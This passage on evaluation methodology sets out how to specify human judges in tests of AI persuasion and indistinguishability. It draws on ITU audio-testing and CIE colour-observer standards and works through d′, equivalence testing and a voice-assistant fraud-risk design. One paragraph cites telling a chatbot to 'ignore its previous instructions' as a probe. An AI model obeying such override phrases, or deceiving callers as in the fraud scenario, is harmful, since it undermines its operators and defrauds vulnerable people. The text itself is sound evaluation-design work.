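| EU code of practice | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | No comparison |

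The two audiences in the EU code require different tests. A small average shift across a large population could decide a close election, so a tester would need thousands of ordinary participants to detect it. For a minister or a central banker, the test should measure whether the model can change one decision by a well-informed person with advisers, and an average from online workers is almost no evidence of that. The code also places particular emphasis on influence that people don't know about or can't reasonably detect. An experienced negotiator may notice a sales tactic that most voters would miss, so the same conversation could raise this concern for only one of the two audiences.

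## How to specify the observer in an evaluation

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's persuasion thresholds mostly do not specify whose beliefs have to change. Engineers who test sound and colour have avoided this kind of gap for decades by specifying the observer in their standards, and AI evaluators can borrow a good deal from them.

### Two kinds of listener and a standard eye

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has opposite rules on who should listen in two kinds of listening test. *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996) covers telephone connections and relies on untrained listeners, because a telephone has to work for anyone. *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015) covers faults too small to notice without tight experimental control, and accepts only listeners with expertise in detecting them.

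ITU makes its expert panel test demanding because consumers will use a new system for a long time, in many different conditions, and may eventually notice problems they would miss in one afternoon. It doesn't primarily intend the panel's results to apply to the general public. Long-term use is a good reason to use experts when testing a chatbot that someone talks to every day, but a poor one when testing a single phone call from a stranger.

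In the expert test, the listener switches freely between three clips, A, B and C. A is the original recording. One of B and C is the original again and the other is the processed version, and neither the listener nor the tester knows which is which. The listener grades B and C against A, from 5 (no perceptible difference) down to 1 (a very annoying one), and the tester subtracts the hidden original's grade from the processed version's. Someone who can't hear the difference will average about zero. ITU lets testers discard the results of such listeners, but never those of listeners who merely disagree with the average.

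Colour science uses a fixed observer instead of a panel. Two paints can reflect different mixtures of wavelengths and still look identical, rather like an AI text that a detector can identify and a reader can't. ISO's *Colorimetry* (2007) explains why asking people whether two colours match is unsatisfactory: it takes time, and people with normal colour vision disagree. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) therefore averaged the matches that 17 people had made and, in 1931, published the result as a standard observer. (The CIE calls this an "ideal observer", but it means a fixed reference, not the statistically best judge.)

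The CIE standard observer for color is a table of numbers, so laboratories in different countries and decades can get comparable results without testing people. The table has hardly changed since 1931, and neither has human color vision. People's ideas of how AI talks can change within a year or two, so a similar table for AI detection would soon be out of date. The nearest equivalent is a fixed set of human and AI outputs that every new panel judges.

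Some colour work also needs more than an average observer. Asano, Fairchild and Blondé (2016), in *Individual Colorimetric Observer Model*, point out that tasks such as colour grading benefit from knowing the range of matches that different people would make. In 1989 a CIE committee proposed a second observer to represent this variation, but several researchers found that the variation it represented was much too small. Asano and colleagues instead simulate thousands of individual observers, who vary in eight properties of the eye.

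### What to state about the judges

An AI evaluation needs to specify at least the following.

| What to state | Example of how it changes the result |
|---|---|
| Population | LLaMa with a persona won 45% of its games against students and 65% against Prolific workers |
| Prior exposure to AI | In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answers, but no better at picking out the human ones |
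| Tools | A judge with the watermark key can identify text that looks normal to everyone else |
| Time | With three minutes per question, Wen's evaluators got over 40% of their verdicts wrong even before RLHF |
| Whether judges can ask questions | Interrogators were right in 64.8% of one set of conversations, and students who only read the transcripts in 48.6% |
| Incentives | Paying people for correct answers improved their discrimination between true and false news |
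| Warning | Only 41% of radiologists mentioned AI before they learned that some X-rays were fake, though they then judged 75% correctly |
| Actual and stated base rate | A judge with a d′ of 1 and the best cut-off misses 31% of AI items when half are AI, and 96% when a tenth are |
| Material per judgement | A d′ of 0.3 per message gives 58% correct on one message from each source, and 93% on fifty independent ones |
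| Human comparison group | Detectors flagged 61% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written |
| How judges are combined | Russell's readers made 12 to 64 mistakes each on 300 articles, and their majority verdict made one |

The evaluator should also publish the exact question, because "Which is the AI?" and "Which is the human?" can produce different scores.

A time limit can affect the machine's behaviour as well as the interrogator's. Temtsin and colleagues warn that a chatbot could use up a fixed period with long replies, leaving the interrogator less time for questions. They suggest booking about 23 minutes for each game between a person and a machine, or 44 if the study also includes Turing's game between a man and a woman. They base these figures on how long their own interrogators took, and intend them for scheduling rather than as time limits.

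The test material needs similar care. The ITU requires testers to search for recordings that stress each system, because an easy recording can make a poor system sound perfect. But it excludes artificial sounds designed to break a particular system. Evaluators of AI have to make the same distinction. Telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions seems fair in a test of whether anyone can expose it, but it would make a test of everyday deception unrealistic.

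### What to report

The main result should be d′ or the AUC, with a confidence interval. If a tester collects n judgements of AI items and m of human items, and all are independent, the standard error of d′ is approximately the square root of

H(1 − H)/[n·φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F)/[m·φ(z(F))²]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. With 100 judgements of each kind, a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, d′ is 0.51 and the standard error is 0.18. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.16 to 0.86, which corresponds to anything from 54% to 73% correct in a forced choice. Two hundred judgements can establish that people have some ability, but not whether it is slight or considerable.

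For forced-choice tests, the evaluator should also report accuracy, because researchers calculate d′ in different ways. An accuracy of 55% is a d′ of 0.18 with the usual √2 adjustment and 0.25 on the scale that Zhao and colleagues use. If a rule allowed a d′ of up to 0.2, this result would pass on the first scale and fail on the second.

An evaluation should report the criterion, c, alongside d′. It should also report the base rate and how serious each kind of mistake is, since the best cut-off depends on both. In an evaluation of persuasion, the corresponding result is how far people's beliefs moved beyond what the evidence warranted.

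The evaluator should also report how much judges differ, after removing differences due to chance. Suppose each judge makes 20 forced choices and their scores have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. If they were all guessing, chance would produce a standard deviation of 11.2. Subtracting the variances leaves √(13² − 11.2²) ≈ 7 points of real variation. Asano and colleagues made a similar correction. When they combined published estimates of how much eyes differ, their model tended to exaggerate the variation in people's colour matches, probably because the estimates included measurement error. They therefore halved the estimates for the eye's light-sensitive pigments.

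This calculation requires several judgements from each person. Zhao and colleagues took only one from each, which prevented anyone from getting tired or learning from earlier pairs. But this means nobody can tell whether a score of 65% comes from judges of similar ability or from a skilled minority among people who are guessing.

Finally, the evaluator should run the best available detector on the same items, to check whether the judges missed information that was there.

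### Showing that a difference is small

To set a threshold for harm, the tester can divide the number of mistakes that would be acceptable by the expected number of encounters, which gives a maximum rate. If the claim is that AI output is indistinguishable from human work, there are no victims to count, so the tester has to choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter. In both cases, the developer should have to collect enough data to show that the true value is within the limit.

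Jones and Bergen's rule makes smaller studies easier to pass, because they are less likely to find a significant difference. If interrogators can identify a machine 60% of the time, it would still pass nearly four times out of five in a study with 37 games and the usual two-sided test at the 5% level.

Temtsin and colleagues' comparison game has the same problem. The men who posed as women succeeded in 57% of games, with a confidence interval of 41% to 72%, so their success rate was not significantly different from 50%. This uncertainty hardly matters for GPT-4-Turbo, which did far worse, but a machine that fooled half of the interrogators might be well below the human standard or comfortably above it.

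An equivalence test requires the tester to show similarity rather than assume it. Suppose the tester decides in advance that a forced-choice accuracy between 45% and 55% is close enough to chance. The tester then runs two tests, one to rule out an accuracy of 55% or more and the other to rule out 45% or less. If each uses a 5% significance level, both succeed only when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%.

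To find the sample size, start with the standard error, which is 0.5/√n when accuracy is near 50%. The observed accuracy has to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside both limits. If judges really are guessing, their observed accuracy will vary by chance, and a study with 80% power can afford to miss 10% of the time on each side. That requires another 1.282 standard errors, so

(1.645 + 1.282) × 0.5/√n = 0.05

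which gives n ≈ 857, or about 860 independent judgements. A successful test shows that d′ lies between about −0.18 and 0.18.

The tester needs more judgements under less convenient assumptions. If the true accuracy is 52%, the number rises to about 1,700, because 52% is closer to the upper limit. Halving the margin to 2.5 points raises it to about 3,400. Replacing the fixed 50% with a measured human benchmark, as in Turing's comparison, also raises it to about 3,400, because the tester needs about 1,700 games of each kind.

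Repeated judgements from the same people also provide less information than independent ones. If each judge makes m judgements and any two by the same judge have a correlation of ρ, the tester has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 judgements each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so a test that would need 860 independent judgements needs about 1,670. The tester has to make a similar adjustment when many judges see the same items.

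The margin has to apply to the amount of material that people will encounter, because a small advantage over chance on single messages can become large over many. If a judge gets 55% right on single messages, an ideal observer with the same d′ per message would get 81% right with fifty independent messages from each source.

An equivalence test still can't show whether judges missed a difference because the imitation was good or because they were bad at judging. The ITU's solution is to include anchors, which are recordings with known faults that experts can detect and inexperienced listeners can't. Failing to find a difference counts as evidence only if the listeners identify the anchors. If some listeners don't, the tester has to replace those listeners and run the test again.

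ELIZA served a similar purpose in Jones and Bergen's study, but it was easy to spot. Spotting it showed that interrogators were paying attention, but they might still have missed a subtle difference. A better anchor for expert judges would be a system that a qualified panel has detected and ordinary users have missed, such as GPT-4o writing articles.

Testers should use anchors, not the test items, to decide which judges to keep. The ITU does allow testers to discard listeners whose grades on the test recordings look like guesses. But if 100 people were all guessing, about five would pass that check by luck, and the results from those five would make the difference seem audible.

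### A complete specification for a voice assistant

Suppose a company is about to launch an assistant that makes phone calls for its users, for example to book a table at a restaurant. The assistant begins each call by announcing that it is an AI. The company wants to know whether people notice and understand the announcement, and how much a fraudster could do with the assistant. It also wants to advertise the voice, without the announcement, as indistinguishable from a human caller's. The table gives a specification for each purpose.

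| | Disclosure | Fraud risk | Indistinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | People who take bookings, and a separate group aged 75 or over | People aged 75 or over who live alone | 84 examiners who have qualified on recent AI voices |
| Prior exposure to AI | Any, recorded afterwards | Any, recorded afterwards | Recent practice with labelled calls |
| Task | Say afterwards who or what called | Decide whether to give the caller a dummy passcode | Say which of two callers is the AI |
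| Warning | None | Only the bank's usual advice on fraud | Full |
| Actual base rate | Half the calls are from AI | A third are AI fraud, a third human fraud and a third genuine | One AI caller in every pair |
| Stated base rate | None | None | The true one |
| Material | One live call | One live call | 20 pairs of two-minute live calls, with a new voice in each call |
| Questions | Whatever people naturally ask | Whatever people naturally ask | Anything |
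| Tools | None | None, but people may hang up and ring the bank | None, with a detector scored separately |
| Incentive | Flat fee | Fee, with a bonus for handling the call correctly | Bonus for each correct answer |
| Human comparison | Booking staff | Actors with the same fraud script, and bank staff | People making the same kinds of call |
| Combining judges | Each group separately | One rate for the group | Average accuracy, and each examiner's score |
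| Pass mark | At most 4 of 181 in each group take the AI for a person | At most 4 of 181 give the AI the passcode | 90% interval between 45% and 55%, with all anchors identified |

For disclosure, the company has decided that no more than 5% of people in either group should believe afterwards that they spoke to a person. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of four or fewer mistakes among 181 people would be just under 5%, so passing is good evidence that the rate is lower. A test that allowed no mistakes among 59 people would be equally strict, but an assistant with a true rate of 1% would pass it only 55% of the time, compared with 96% for the larger test. The calls from booking staff show whether people have started to label everyone a machine.

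The 5% limit for fraud comes from a different calculation. Suppose the company can detect and close a fraudster's account within 400 calls, and won't launch if one fraudster could produce more than 20 victims. The maximum rate is then 20/400 = 5%. If the fraudster could make 20,000 calls, the limit would be 0.1%, and the company would need about 3,000 participants even if none of them gave away the passcode. Reducing the number of calls an account can make would be much easier than proving that the rate is below 0.1%.

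Comparing the assistant with the actors shows whether it is more persuasive than a human fraudster, but being no more persuasive isn't enough for it to pass, since a machine can make far more calls. The genuine calls show whether people can tell fraud from real requests or refuse everyone. This is the company's least realistic test. People may guard a dummy passcode less carefully than a real one, or more carefully because they know they are in a study, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

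To test indistinguishability, 84 examiners judge 20 pairs each, giving 1,680 judgements, which is just enough if the correlation between judgements by the same examiner is 0.05. If the examiners were right in 52% of pairs, the 90% interval would run from 49.2% to 54.8% and the assistant would narrowly pass, but it would fail if they were right in 53%. The company needs a new voice for each call because examiners would otherwise soon recognise the assistant's usual voice, however human it sounded.

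One or two of the 84 examiners would probably get at least 15 of their 20 pairs right by luck. The company should therefore retest the best scorers on fresh pairs. If one of them keeps succeeding, the company can't claim that nobody can tell the difference, even if the examiners' average score is 50%. If only the detector succeeds, the company can still make the claim about human listeners, but not about software.

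### Cost and the convenient observer

All this costs more than showing a few hundred people some recordings. The indistinguishability test takes 112 hours of examiners' time and 56 of human callers' time. At an assumed $40 an hour for examiners and $20 for callers, wages come to about $5,600, not counting recruitment, training and anchors. That seems affordable for a company that wants to advertise the result, but perhaps not for a university laboratory that wants to test ten assistants.

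A cheaper test can come first. ITU (2023) describes a shorter listening test that uses specialists who already know what kinds of fault to expect, so fewer trials give a reliable result. The test may miss small faults but must detect large ones. Here, five specialists could judge 20 pairs each. If they were right on 70 of the 100 pairs, the company could drop its claim without hiring the other examiners.

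Recruiting online also saves money. ITU (2021) gives guidance on speech tests in which people listen at home on their own devices, but treats them as a complement to laboratory tests. Home testing suits the disclosure test well because people normally answer calls on their own phones. It is less suitable for the examiners because a poor connection could hide the differences they are listening for.

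A more serious objection is that a company could choose whichever observers suit it. It could test five populations and publish only the best result. If the assistant had a 20% chance of passing each test by luck, it would pass at least one about 67% of the time.

The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers file their plan with a public registry before collecting any data. The plan should fix the observer, the threshold, the sample size and the rules for excluding people, and commit the company to publishing every result. It should also set a stopping point, because repeated checks increase the risk of a false positive. ITU allows testers to analyse results as they arrive and stop once the results are significant, but a tester who checks five times at equal intervals, using a 5% test each time, will find a nonexistent difference about 14% of the time.

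Temtsin and colleagues preregistered their study and reported their exclusions, so readers can check how much the exclusions could matter. They dropped five of the 42 games with GPT-4-Turbo. Even if GPT-4-Turbo had won all five, interrogators would have been right in 36 of 42 games (86%), and the model would still have clearly failed.

Preregistration can't stop a company from choosing a lenient observer in advance, or from filing several plans and hoping nobody looks up the others. A standard that ties the observer to the purpose of the test would leave less room for this. Colour science has such a standard. The 1931 observer is for small patches of colour, up to about 4 degrees across (roughly two thumbs' width at arm's length). Larger patches have a separate observer from 1964, based on 67 people. A paint manufacturer whose colours fail to match under the appropriate observer can't switch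 to the other one, because the size of the patch determines which observer applies.
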